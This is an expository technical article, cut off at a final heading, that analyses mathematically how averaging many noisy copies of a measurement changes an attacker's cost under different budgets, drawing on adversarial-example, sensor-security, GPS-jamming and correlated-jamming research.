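# How redundant noisy copies of an input raise the cost of adversarial attacks

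## Estimating one quantity from many noisy observations

An adversarial attack is a deliberate, usually small change to the input of a system that estimates or classifies something, chosen to make the output wrong. Many systems measure the same thing several times. A car may detect one pedestrian with two cameras and a radar, and a weather station may carry three thermometers. Engineers build in this redundancy to guard against faults and random error, but it may also protect against deliberate tampering. Whether it does, and by how much, can be calculated exactly for simple statistical models, but the results are messier for trained neural networks.

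Take ten thermometers in one room. The room has a single true temperature, and each instrument shows it with an error of its own. Let U be the true temperature, counted in degrees above or below what one would expect of such a room, and let X_i be the reading of thermometer i. Then

X_i = U + W_i, for i = 1, …, n,

where W_i is the error of that thermometer. U is the source variable, the hidden quantity that the system tries to recover, and each X_i is a copy (or view) of it. The model treats U as Gaussian, which means that it follows the bell curve, with mean zero and variance a². So before anyone looks at an instrument, the temperature probably lies within a degrees or so of the expected value. The errors are Gaussian too, with mean zero and variance σ², and they are independent of U and of one another. Independence carries most of the weight in what follows. Ten thermometers that left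 the factory with the same calibration fault do not satisfy it.

### What averaging does

The obvious way to combine ten readings is to average them. Their average, X̄, equals U plus the average of the errors. The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of n errors has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average error has variance σ²/n. If each thermometer is typically off by half a degree, the average of ten readings is typically off by 0.16 degrees, and the average of a hundred by 0.05.

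It may seem wasteful to boil ten numbers down to one. Under this model it costs nothing. The probability of a set of readings x_1, …, x_n, given that the true temperature is u, depends on u only through the sum of the squares (x_i − u)², and that sum splits in two:

Σ(x_i − u)² = n(x̄ − u)² + Σ(x_i − x̄)².

The second term does not contain u. It measures how much the thermometer readings differ from one another, which gives no information about the true temperature if σ is known. Two thermometers showing 19 and 21 degrees then support the same conclusions about the room as two showing 20 and 20. Statisticians call the average a sufficient statistic because, once you know it, the individual readings add no information about the unknown quantity.

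This depends on the errors following a bell curve. If each error were instead equally likely to fall anywhere between minus and plus half a degree, and never outside, the lowest and highest readings alone would hold all the information.

The spread among readings is useless for estimating U in the clean model, which assumes that nobody has tampered with the instruments. In practice, it is the first place to look for a faulty or tampered sensor. The US Climate Reference Network uses it this way. According to NOAA's *Measurements*, a page on the network's instruments, each station has three independent thermometers, and the official hourly temperature is sometimes their median and sometimes an average of some of them, depending on which ones agree to within 0.3°C.

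### The best possible estimate

Estimates are usually scored by mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value. For the plain average of n copies, this is σ²/n. An estimate can do slightly better by using what was known about the room beforehand, which the plain average ignores. If a reading is far from the expected temperature, part of the gap is probably error, so the estimate should move back toward the expected value.

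To see by how much, multiply the average by some factor c between 0 and 1. The error of cX̄ has two sources, the part of U that the factor cuts off and the noise that it lets through:

(1 − c)²a² + c²σ²/n.

This is smallest at c = na²/(na² + σ²), where it equals

a²σ²/(na² + σ²).

For Gaussian variables, this rescaled average is the conditional mean, the expected value of U given the readings. No estimate has a lower mean-squared error than the conditional mean.

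With a = σ = 1, the prior uncertainty about the room's temperature is as large as the error of one thermometer. The table below shows the results, with mutual information as a second measure in the last column.

| Copies n | Error of the plain average | Best achievable error | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 3.33 |

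The prior knowledge matters a good deal with one thermometer and hardly at all with a hundred. With no thermometer, the lowest possible mean squared error is 1, the variance of U.

### Mutual information

Mean squared error measures the accuracy of one particular estimate, while mutual information measures how much information the observations contain about the source variable U, regardless of how they are used. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the observations' probability given U to their overall probability, averaged over all the values that U and the observations can take. It is zero when the observations are independent of U and grows as they determine U more precisely. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits.

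For n Gaussian copies the formula is

I = ½ log(1 + na²/σ²).

The number of copies n affects the formula only through the signal-to-noise ratio na²/σ², so ten thermometers are as informative as one with a tenth of the noise variance. The best achievable error is a² · 2^(−2I), with I in bits. The information and the error therefore determine each other here, and each extra bit cuts the error to a quarter.

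Outside the Gaussian case, the relationship between information and error is less simple, but the two are still linked. Guo, Shamai and Verdú proved in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels* that mutual information (in natural-log units) grows with the signal-to-noise ratio at a rate of exactly half the lowest achievable mean squared error. The noise has to be Gaussian, but the source can have any distribution with finite variance, including a yes-or-no label. Their identity also explains the diminishing returns in the table, because each new copy adds information in proportion to the error that is left. The first thermometer adds half a bit, and the ninety that take the count from ten to a hundred add only 1.6 bits in total.

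Mutual information is also a natural measure for an attacker. When U is Gaussian, no estimator can achieve a mean squared error below a² · 2^(−2I), whatever form the observations take and whoever has tampered with them. This bound holds because Gaussian errors have the highest entropy for a given mean square, so any other error with the same entropy has at least as large a mean square. An attacker who reduces I therefore raises the minimum error for every estimator.

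### How an attack differs from noise

Modern research on such attacks began with images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a change to an image too slight for people to notice could make a deep network misclassify it. They found the change by searching for the one that would most increase the network's prediction error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described adversarial examples as the result of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". In one demonstration, they changed each pixel of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer.

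Adversarial attacks remain a problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes them as evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters a trained model's inputs but not the model itself, and notes a history of published defenses that stronger attacks later broke. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, the standard design for images, with random weights. They proved that under mild conditions a single step of gradient descent finds an adversarial example at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d from the input, where ‖x‖ is the input's length as a vector and d is the number of values in it. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is about 388, so ignoring constants, the change is about a quarter of one percent of the image's vector length.

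In the thermometer model, an adversarial perturbation is an extra term E_i that somebody adds to each reading, so that the system receives

Z_i = X_i + E_i.

E_i has the same mathematical form as the noise W_i, but the attacker chooses E_i and can make it point in the same direction in every copy.

Suppose a hundred thermometer readings each move by one degree. If a coin flip decides whether each one goes up or down, the movements mostly cancel, and the average typically shifts by a tenth of a degree. If an attacker moves them all up, the average shifts by a full degree, however many thermometers there are. A perturbation that adds the same shift to every copy is called coherent, and averaging does not shrink it.

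Goodfellow and colleagues traced neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial attacks to the same arithmetic. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by a small amount ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum moves by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The total change therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes only slightly. Random noise with mean zero does not change the sum on average.

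With a hundred thermometers, the ratio between the chosen shift and the random one was ten, the square root of the number of thermometers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for any linear classifier with d inputs, noise in a random direction must be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the decision. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only gently, and found that deep networks matched the predictions closely. If an attacker can search only a random m-dimensional subspace, the smallest perturbation that works is about √(d/m) times the unrestricted minimum. An attacker confined to a random one percent of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum, which in a large image may still be too small to see.

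Training on random noise is therefore poor preparation for an adversarial attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits in which they had randomly added or subtracted a fixed amount at every pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of their adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples of the same strength lowered the error rate to 17.9%.

Averaging noisy copies reduces the noise but does not remove a shift shared by all of them. More copies do, however, increase the total change an attacker must make to shift the average. To shift the average of a hundred thermometers by one degree, an attacker could move every thermometer by one degree or a single thermometer by a hundred degrees. Whether this makes the attack harder depends on whether the attacker is limited by the total size of the change, the change to any one copy, or the number of copies within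 reach.

### Where the question comes from

In *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning*, Yi, Mudumbai and Xu (2020) ask how far an attacker can degrade even a theoretically optimal decision system. Most earlier work had treated adversarial fragility as a defect of particular machine-learning systems that a better design could remove. If the optimal system is fragile too, the fragility comes from the statistics of the problem, and no redesign of the classifier will remove it.

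To pose the question without reference to any one system, they defined the attack through mutual information. The attacker chooses the perturbation E that minimizes the mutual information between U and X + E, subject to a limit on the average squared size of E. This attacker is strong because it can use both the true value of U and the clean reading X to choose E. The set-up borrows from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory behind lossy compression, which calculates how much information must survive if a signal may change by no more than a given amount. Like an engineer compressing a file, the attacker tries to discard as much information as the permitted distortion allows, but it distorts X, which depends on U, and leaves U itself unchanged.

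They found that attacks become much less effective when the system has many independent observations of the source variable. They took this as support for the feature compression hypothesis, which they had proposed earlier. According to this hypothesis, a deep network learns to rely on a few features that are enough to classify clean data accurately and ignores the rest as redundant, so an attacker only has to change those few.

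Yi and colleagues also argue that an attack defined in this way transfers by construction, because lost information hurts any system that relies on the signal. That goes a little too far. The loss lowers the best attainable performance, but a badly built system may already perform so far below that level that the loss doesn't affect it.

More importantly, a system can suffer badly even when the mutual information is unchanged. For example, the coherent one-degree shift removes no information about U, because someone who knows that every reading is a degree too high can subtract the degree, but anyone who doesn't know this will be wrong by a degree. Minimum mutual information thus describes the damage to a defender who knows the attacker's statistical behaviour and makes the best use of the information that is left. Most real systems are in a worse position.

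## Three ways to measure an attacker's budget

Whether a hundred thermometers are harder to fool than one has no answer until somebody says what the attacker is short of. An intruder with a screwdriver may reach only a few instruments. Someone who can alter the whole data feed reaches all of them, but has to keep each change small enough to escape notice. Let E_1, …, E_n be the changes that the attacker adds to the n copies. Three limits on them are in common use:

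- The total budget r limits the length of the whole perturbation: √(E_1² + … + E_n²) ≤ r.
- The per-copy budget t limits each change separately: |E_i| ≤ t for every i.
- The copy-count budget q limits how many of the E_i may differ from zero. Those that do may take any value.

Papers on image classifiers write these budgets as ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0 limits, with pixels in place of copies. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves bounds on how robust any image classifier can be, and the strength of those bounds depends heavily on the norm.

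A total budget can also limit the average squared length of the perturbation to D, as in the minimum-information attack of Yi and colleagues. This is looser than a hard limit of r = √D, because the attacker can exceed r at some times by staying below it at others. With a hundred thermometers and r = 10, the attacker can raise the average reading by one degree in each hour. With D = 100, the attacker can also leave the readings alone for ninety-nine hours and raise the average reading by ten degrees in the hundredth.

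A limit on how far each copy moves also limits the total. If none of the n copies moves by more than t, the squares of their movements sum to at most nt², so the total is at most √n·t. *When cheap gradients fail* (2026), a study of attacks on quantum classifiers, uses this conversion to set its total budgets. It also gives a second reason for the √n, which is that random noise of standard deviation t on every input has about the same length, so a detector that measures only length cannot distinguish that noise from an attack.

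Converting in the other direction gives a much weaker bound. A total budget of 10 on a hundred thermometers allows a change of one degree on each or ten degrees on a single one. A copy-count budget alone doesn't limit r or t.

### Moving the average

The attack puts the plain average off by (E_1 + … + E_n)/n. Suppose the attacker wants this error to equal δ.

Under a total budget r, the attacker does best by changing every copy equally, because for a given sum of squares, the ordinary sum is largest when all the terms are equal (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The attacker adds r/√n to every copy, which moves the average by the same amount, so a shift of δ requires r = √n·δ. Under a per-copy budget t, the attacker also adds the same amount to every copy and needs t = δ, whatever n is. Under a copy-count budget, changing a single copy is enough if it can move by nδ.

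For δ = 1 degree, the costs are:

| Copies n | Total budget r | Per-copy budget t | Copies to control | Change to that one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Ninety-nine extra thermometers make the attack ten times as expensive in the second column and no more expensive in the third.

The attack in the last column is hard to carry out on real instruments. Nobody would believe an office thermometer that reads a hundred degrees too high, and a median of the readings would hardly respond to it. If the attacker cannot plausibly falsify any reading by more than 20 degrees, they must falsify five thermometers instead of one. In general, changing q copies by at most t each shifts the average by at most qt/n, so shifting it by δ requires qt ≥ nδ. Under this limit, redundancy does make the attack harder, because the number of copies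 the attacker must change grows in proportion to n rather than √n.

Several papers combine limits in this way. In *Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator* (2018), a disturbance of bounded size affects the system while an attacker changes the readings of up to ρ sensors arbitrarily. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) fixes the sum B of the absolute changes to an image and adds a cap c on the change to any single value, then lowers c to measure how much of the attack's effect remains. An attacker can shift a plain average of n values by B/n if nc is at least B, however unevenly the change is spread, and by only c if the cap is tighter. Image classifiers weight their inputs unequally, so concentrating the change on a few influential values can have a larger effect.

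The factor √n also appears when the copies carry no noise. Shafahi and colleagues considered enlarging images of handwritten digits by replacing every pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that the Euclidean budget needed to fool every possible classifier grows by exactly the factor b, which equals √n because each original pixel now has n = b² copies. Measured per pixel, the required budget stays the same, because the attacker can enlarge the old perturbation along with the image without changing any pixel by more than before.

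The analysis so far holds the shift δ fixed as n grows, which somewhat overstates the defender's advantage. People often add instruments to get a more precise average, and then a smaller shift already does harm. The typical error of the average is σ/√n. To cause a shift of that size, the attacker needs a total budget of √n · σ/√n = σ, however many copies there are, and a per-copy budget of σ/√n, which falls as copies are added. With σ = 0.5 degrees and a hundred thermometers, shifting each reading by 0.05 degrees raises the typical error from 0.05 to about 0.07 degrees. Redundancy raises the total budget needed to cause a fixed amount of harm, but it doesn't protect the extra precision in the same way.

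### Coordination

None of the three budgets measures whether the changes to different copies are coordinated. Moving every copy by t in the same direction and moving each copy by t in its own random direction both give a total length of √n·t, a per-copy size of t and n altered copies. But the coordinated perturbation moves the average by t, while the random one typically moves it by only t/√n.

Even weakly correlated changes can move the average much further than independent ones. If the changes are still ±t but any two of them have correlation ρ, the average typically moves by t·√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n). With ρ = 0.1 and a hundred copies, that is 0.33t, more than three times the 0.1t that independent changes would produce. As n grows, the shift levels off near √ρ·t, so a defender can count on an attacker's changes cancelling out only if they are very nearly independent.

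Coordinating an attack on a plain average is also easy. Every reading has the same positive weight, so accomplices at different thermometers only have to agree to push their readings up. They don't need to know the true temperature or each other's readings. An attacker facing a classifier with both positive and negative weights must first find out which inputs have which sign.

Security research on sensors usually assumes a worst-case attacker. *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (2019) lets the attacker control up to q sensors and add any false amounts to their readings, including amounts correlated across sensors and over time. The attacker also knows the estimator and the true state. The paper acknowledges that the attacker might need a separate sensor network to learn the true state, but keeps the assumption because it covers the worst case.

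### Shifting an estimate or destroying information

So far the attacker has wanted to push the estimate a chosen distance in a chosen direction. An attacker may instead want to make the readings useless. For satellite navigation, *GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes spoofing, in which a transmitter sends fake satellite signals so that receivers compute a false location of the attacker's choosing, from jamming, in which strong noise drowns out the real signals so that receivers can't compute a location.

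The two aims require different perturbations. A fixed shift destroys no information, so an attacker who wants to destroy it has to make the perturbation unpredictable or use knowledge of U. An attacker who knows the true temperature could subtract its deviation U from every reading, leaving only the instruments' own errors. This perturbation has an average squared length of na², and an attacker with a smaller budget can remove part of the information.

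Here too, an attacker does more damage by coordinating the noise across readings. With a = σ = 1, a hundred thermometers together supply 3.33 bits about the temperature. If the attacker adds independent random noise of variance 1 to each reading, the information falls only to 2.84 bits. If the attacker instead adds the same random number, also of variance 1, to all hundred readings, it falls to 0.50 bits, about what a single untouched thermometer provides. The added noise has an average squared length of 100 in both cases. More thermometers would not help against the shared noise, because averaging cannot separate it from the temperature.

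Researchers who study classifiers often also distinguish attacks by which mistake the attacker wants. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call an attack targeted if it must produce one specific wrong answer (a cat must be classified as a dog) and untargeted if any wrong answer is enough. An untargeted attack can succeed without destroying any information, since it only needs to make one particular classifier err.

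### What attackers actually pay for

The budgets are convenient for mathematics, but Gilmer and colleagues doubted that they usually match the limits on real attackers. Moving an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most images it is a large change under any of the usual norms. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, because the viewers want to see the match and will put up with the changes. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case.

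*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble. The attacker controls a ballot printer and adds faint noise to blank bubbles, and must do so without voters noticing. To set the limits, six US election-security experts looked at printed examples at various strengths and voted on what counted as imperceptible. For attacks limited by the number of altered pixels, they chose one pixel, and the next strength on offer was ten. Altering ten pixels produces a total absolute change of at most 10, on a scale where black to white is 1, but for attacks limited by total absolute change, the same experts accepted 20. Whether people notice a change seems to depend on how concentrated it is, as well as on its size.

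Printing and scanning the images changed the ranking of the attacks. On the digital images, the per-pixel attack fooled one of the networks, VGG-16, every time. After the researchers printed and scanned the same kind of images, that attack never fooled VGG-16, while the attack with a limit on the sum of absolute changes lowered the network's accuracy to 71%.

The number of ballots the attacker must alter is more of a constraint. A tally averages votes that count +1, −1 or 0, so each ballot can move the result only a limited amount and the attacker must alter many. Kamal and colleagues derive that if officials discard ballots with two marked candidates, and the noise always registers as a vote, the attacker needs roughly a fraction Δ/(1 + Δ − p) of all ballots, where p is the leader's share and Δ the lead. For a 51 to 49 race that is 3.9%. With 100,000 voters and a 95% chance of success, their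 full formula gives 4.9%. A single compromised printer might produce all of these ballots, so their number is a better measure of the risk of discovery than of the attacker's effort.

With radio, the number of copies overstates the attacker's cost even more. If a ship carries ten GPS receivers, each providing a copy of its position, one transmitter can jam them all. The copy-count budget is ten, but the attacker pays for only one device, and jamming an eleventh receiver would cost nothing extra. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) describes an emitter that unintentionally transmitted on a GPS frequency and disrupted receivers within about 50 nautical miles on the ground. Many systems with an independent backup source of timing had little or no trouble. In November 2026, around fifty aircraft over the Netherlands lost GPS for about twenty minutes, probably because of jamming, according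 to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026).

Spoofing the ten receivers is harder only if somebody compares their reported positions. Tippenhauer, Pöpper and colleagues showed in *On the Requirements for Successful GPS Spoofing Attacks* that an attacker can easily send any number of receivers to one false location. Receivers at opposite ends of the ship would then report the same spot, which gives the attack away. To keep the distances between them right, the attacker could aim a separate antenna at each receiver, so the number of antennas would grow in proportion to the number of receivers. Tibaldo and colleagues found that four or more synchronized transmitters, placed in line with the satellites they imitate, can spoof any number of receivers in an area while keeping those distances right. In their tests, the reported distance between two receivers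 about ten metres apart stayed accurate to within a metre on average. An attacker may thus need one transmitter, one per receiver, or a fixed handful, and the number grows with the number of copies only in the second case.

Ten cameras on separate networks fit that budget much better. An intruder who breaks into one network can replace that camera's picture with anything, but gains no access to the other nine. The fit depends on each camera requiring a separate attack, though. If all ten share a factory password, the second break-in takes almost no effort. And a person who walks through the scene in a deceptively patterned jacket affects every camera's picture without breaking into any network.

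Counting how many copies an attacker changes is nearly pointless when the copies are ten neighbouring pixels in one photograph, such as ten pixels of the same white wall, because anyone who can edit the file can change all ten as easily as one. The per-copy budget t is the natural measure here, and under it the extra pixels do not protect their average at all. But t need not be the same everywhere in the picture. Shafahi and colleagues show a photograph of an ox in which small changes to every pixel visibly spoil the smooth sky, while changes to a small subset of pixels go unnoticed in the grass.

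## The least information an attacker can leave in Gaussian copies

In the minimum-information attack of Yi and colleagues, the attacker chooses the perturbation E_1, …, E_n to minimize the mutual information I(U; Z) within a budget D. The perturbation may depend on the true temperature U, the instruments' errors and fresh random numbers. Yi and colleagues prove that this problem is convex, so any attack that no small adjustment can improve is optimal.

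### One noisy reading

Their Theorem 3.1 deals with a single thermometer, X = U + W. The best perturbation follows a bell curve jointly with U and W, so two numbers describe how it depends on them. One is x, the covariance of the perturbation with the true temperature. It is negative for an attacker who pushes the reading back toward the value that everyone expected anyway. The other is y, the covariance with the instrument's error, which is positive for an attacker who exaggerates that error. The information left is −½ log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between U and the attacked reading:

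ρ² = (a² + x)² / (a²(a² + σ² + D + 2x + 2y)).

The attacker picks x and y to make this as small as possible, subject to x²/a² + y²/σ² ≤ D.

No attack with correlation ρ can leave less information than −½ log(1 − ρ²), and a Gaussian attack leaves exactly that much. The proof bounds the entropy of the error in the best linear estimate of U from the attacked reading, using the fact that a Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with the same variance.

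Yi and colleagues found the best x and y by searching a grid of values. With a² = 0.75, σ² = 0.1 and D = 0.1, the attack left about 0.6 bits. Raising the noise variance to 1 reduced this to about 0.2 bits, while raising the attack budget to 1 instead reduced it to zero. Extra noise therefore does less harm than the same amount of extra attack power when the attacker can choose how to direct it.

### Many readings without noise

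Theorem 3.2 introduces redundancy through n readings, each a weighted sum of m independent source variables with variance 1. In matrix form, the readings are HU, with no noise term. The result depends on H through its singular values s_1, …, s_k, which measure how strongly the readings register k independent combinations of the source variables. For example, if four exact thermometers hang in one room and a fifth hangs in another, the squared singular values are 4 and 1.

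The attacker has to divide the budget among these combinations. Yi and colleagues call their rule for doing so the "falling bar" algorithm. Picture a row of columns with heights s_i², and a horizontal bar at height τ. The attacker pays for the part of each column that lies below the bar, which is D_i = min(τ, s_i²). The bar starts above all the columns and drops until the payments add up to D. The information left is then

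I = ½ Σ log(s_i²/D_i).

In the two-room example with D = 3, the bar is at τ = 2. The attacker uses 1 of the 3 on the room with one thermometer, which erases its information because its column is below the bar. The attacker uses the other 2 on the room with four thermometers, leaving ½ log₂(4/2) = 0.5 bits. Engineers divide up the permitted distortion in the same way when they compress several Gaussian signals at once.

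The printed theorem has two errors. It gives Σs_i as the budget that destroys all information, but in this example that budget is 3 and half a bit survives. The correct budget is Σs_i², here 5, which is the budget needed to cancel every reading and the one the paper's own algorithm uses. The printed formula for the optimal perturbation also has a minus sign where it should have a plus, so an attacker who followed it would reinforce the signal.

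For n exact copies of one source variable with variance a², the rule gives ½ log(na²/D). Doubling the number of copies adds half a bit, and the attacker has to double D to bring the information back down to its previous level. This is the paper's main theoretical support for the claim that redundancy protects, but it assumes the copies have no noise. One exact thermometer would reveal the temperature perfectly, so a second would be useful only against an attacker.

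Yi and colleagues also computed the minimum information for random matrices H. With 50 source variables and D = 2.5, they report that it rose from about 6 to about 120 as the number of readings grew from 5 to 45, and from about 150 to about 200 as the number grew from 55 to 95. Only the second range involves redundancy, because when there are fewer readings than source variables, each new reading is a new combination of those variables. The twentyfold rise in the first range therefore mostly reflects the new information in the added readings, and the fair measure of redundancy in this experiment is the increase of a third in the second range.

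### Many noisy readings

Real thermometers are both noisy and numerous, a case that falls between the two theorems. It has an exact solution all the same.

Since the average holds all the readings' information about U, so does a rescaled version of it,

S = (X_1 + … + X_n)/√n,

Because S includes the factor 1/√n, replacing the readings by S and n − 1 suitably scaled differences among them is a rotation, which preserves the length of any perturbation. Any part of the perturbation that changes the differences is wasted, so the best attack adds the same amount to every copy. This reduces the problem to that of Theorem 3.1, with S as the single reading. S equals √n·U plus noise of variance σ², so its variance is na² + σ².

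A drawing solves it. Treat each random variable with mean zero as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation, and let the cosine of the angle between two arrows be their correlation. U and the noise are uncorrelated, so their arrows are perpendicular. Put the noise on the horizontal axis and U on the vertical one. The arrow for S then runs σ to the right and √n·a upward, and its angle φ above the horizontal satisfies

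tan φ = √n·a/σ.

The correlation between S and U is sin φ. The attacker adds an arrow of length at most √D to S and wants the result to lie as flat as possible, because a horizontal arrow has no correlation with U. The tip of S can move anywhere within a circle of radius √D, and the flattest line from the origin that still meets this circle is its tangent. It lies below S by an angle ψ with

sin ψ = √(D/(na² + σ²)).

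The best attack thus lowers the correlation from sin φ to sin(φ − ψ). The least information that the attacker can leave is −log₂ cos(φ − ψ) bits, and the lowest mean squared error that any estimator can then reach is

a² cos²(φ − ψ).

Information vanishes when the circle touches the horizontal axis, at D = na², which is the cost of subtracting U from every reading.

For one thermometer, the formula agrees with the grid search of Yi and colleagues. In the two cases with D = 0.1 where they found about 0.6 and 0.2 bits, it gives 0.63 and 0.17.

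The drawing also shows how the attacker changes the readings. Take a = σ = 1 and D = 0.25. With one thermometer, the best perturbation is 0.21W − 0.46U, so the attacker uses most of the budget to hide the room's departure from its expected temperature. With ten thermometers, it is 0.45W̄ − 0.07U on every reading, where W̄ is the average of the ten errors. Cancelling a signal that all ten readings carry takes a large total perturbation, while their average error is small and can be enlarged with a much smaller one, so four-fifths of the budget now goes into enlarging that error.

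### How much more copies help

The table below gives the lowest error that any estimator can reach, with a = σ = 1. In one column, the attacker's total budget stays at D = 0.25 as copies are added. In the last column, the attacker has an average power of 0.25 per copy, so D = 0.25n.

| Copies n | No attack | D = 0.25 in total | D = 0.25 per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.195 | 0.518 |
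| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.022 | 0.338 |
| 1000 | 0.0010 | 0.0022 | 0.278 |

With a fixed total attack budget, the error under attack falls toward zero as thermometers are added, and ten attacked thermometers are more accurate than one unattacked thermometer. Erasing all the information also takes ten times as large a budget with ten thermometers as with one. In this sense, Yi and colleagues are right that redundancy makes attacks much less effective.

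Relative to the clean error, though, the attack does more damage as thermometers are added. It multiplies the error by 1.7 with one thermometer, 2.1 with ten and 2.2 with a hundred. For large n, the attacked error is close to (σ + √D)²/n, so the factor approaches (1 + √D/σ)², which is 2.25 here. The attacker destroys 0.37 bits of the information from one thermometer and 0.55 bits of the information from ten. The loss never exceeds log₂(1 + √D/σ), or 0.58 bits, so it matters less and less as the total information grows.

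If the power per copy is fixed at d, then as n grows, φ approaches a right angle, sin ψ approaches √d/a, and the error approaches d. An attacker who can move every thermometer by half a degree leaves a typical error of about half a degree, even when there are very many thermometers. The table shows that the error approaches this limit slowly. With a hundred copies it is still well above 0.25, because the attacker is still using the instruments' own errors.

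A hundred copies with noise are also weaker than the noise-free theorem suggests. The trigonometric identity

cos(φ − ψ) = cos φ cos ψ + sin φ sin ψ

shows why. The typical error under attack is roughly the typical error from noise alone plus the typical error that the attack would cause without noise. With ten copies and D = 0.25, the noise-free formula gives a mean squared error of 0.025 and the clean noisy copies have 0.091. The true figure is 0.195, well above the sum of the two, because an attacker who knows the errors can line the perturbation up with them. The amplitudes add, and squaring the sum brings in a cross term.

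### What the attacker has to know

So far we have assumed that the attacker knows both the true temperature and every instrument's error, which few real attackers do. Radio engineers have studied the same problem for decades as correlated jamming, in which a jammer learns something about the signal and uses it to shape its interference. The transmitted signal corresponds to √n·U, the receiver's noise to the instruments' errors, and the jammer's power to D.

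The least informed attacker knows only that coordination helps, and adds the same random number to every reading. This number has variance D/n, so the total power is D. The lowest achievable error is then a²(σ² + D)/(na² + σ² + D). When the source is Gaussian, a Gaussian random number does the most harm. Diggavi and Cover (2001) studied which additive noise is worst for a communication channel when the noise covariance is limited.

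An attacker who can see the readings, but not the temperature behind them, does a little better. Everything this attacker knows about U comes through S, so the correlations multiply to give sin φ·cos ψ. To achieve this, the attacker subtracts a fraction D/(na² + σ²) of S from S and uses the rest of the budget for random noise. *Quadratically Constrained Myopic Adversarial Channels* (2018) calls this kind of attack "scale-and-babble" and describes the strategy as well known and possibly decades old.

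A third attacker knows U but not the errors, like someone with a perfect thermometer of their own in the room. Kashyap, Başar and Srikant (2004), in *Correlated Jamming on MIMO Gaussian Fading Channels*, solved this case for a channel of constant strength. Translated to copies, and for budgets below na², the best attack subtracts a fraction k of U from every reading and turns whatever power is left into noise, with

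k = min(√(D/(na²)), (D + σ²)/(na²)).

If the square root is the smaller of the two, the attacker uses the whole budget to cancel the signal. Otherwise, the lowest error is a²k.

| Attacker | n = 1, D = 0.25 | n = 10, D = 0.25 | n = 10, D = 2.5 | n = 100, D = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.0099 |
| Adds one blind random number to all copies | 0.556 | 0.111 | 0.259 | 0.206 |
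| Sees only the readings | 0.563 | 0.112 | 0.298 | 0.255 |
| Knows U but not the errors | 0.800 | 0.125 | 0.350 | 0.260 |
| Knows U and the errors | 0.831 | 0.195 | 0.518 | 0.338 |

With one thermometer, knowing the temperature helps the attacker a great deal and knowing the error adds little. With ten thermometers and the same small budget, the reverse is true, because the signal is too strong to cancel and the small average error still limits the defender. Only the attacker who knows that error reaches (σ + √D)²/n for large n. The other three get about (σ² + D)/n, because a perturbation that is independent of the errors adds to their variance, not their amplitude. With a hundred copies and D = 25, the attacker who sees only the readings does nearly as well as the one who knows U, since the average of a hundred readings is very close to U.

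Shafiee and Ulukus, in *Mutual Information Games in Multi-user Channels with Correlated Jamming*, found that a jammer facing two transmitters should divide its power in the same way. It uses only enough power to cancel very weak signals, puts all its power into cancelling somewhat stronger ones, and splits its power between cancelling and noise when the signals are strong. The power it uses against each transmitter is proportional to the received strength of that transmitter's signal. If the jammer has only an eavesdropped, noisy version of the signals, a scaled copy of what it receives plus Gaussian noise is still optimal. In the thermometer model, adding copies strengthens the signal. With D = 0.25 and a = σ = 1, an attacker who knows only U should use the whole budget to cancel U when there are up to six thermometers, and start to mix in noise at seven.

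Knowing the signal can also be useless to a jammer. Kashyap and colleagues proved this for Rayleigh fading, where reflections randomly change the strength and phase of each radio path, and the receiver knows these changes but the jammer does not. A jammer that tries to subtract the signal is then as likely to reinforce it, and it cannot make its interference coherent across the receiving antennas. The best it can do is ignore the signal and send independent noise of equal power to each antenna.

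A defender could produce this effect on purpose. Each of ten sensors could multiply the temperature's deviation by a secret random sign, chosen anew for each measurement, and the receiver could then undo the signs. If an attacker knows U but not the signs or the errors, undoing the signs also gives the attacker's shifts random signs, so they mostly cancel in the average. With D = 2.5, the error is at most 0.111, compared with 0.350 without the secret signs. This method fails against an attacker who can read the copies before altering them. If the attacker knows that the room is three degrees too warm, a reading of about minus three reveals that the sensor flipped its sign.

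### A defender who knows only the budget

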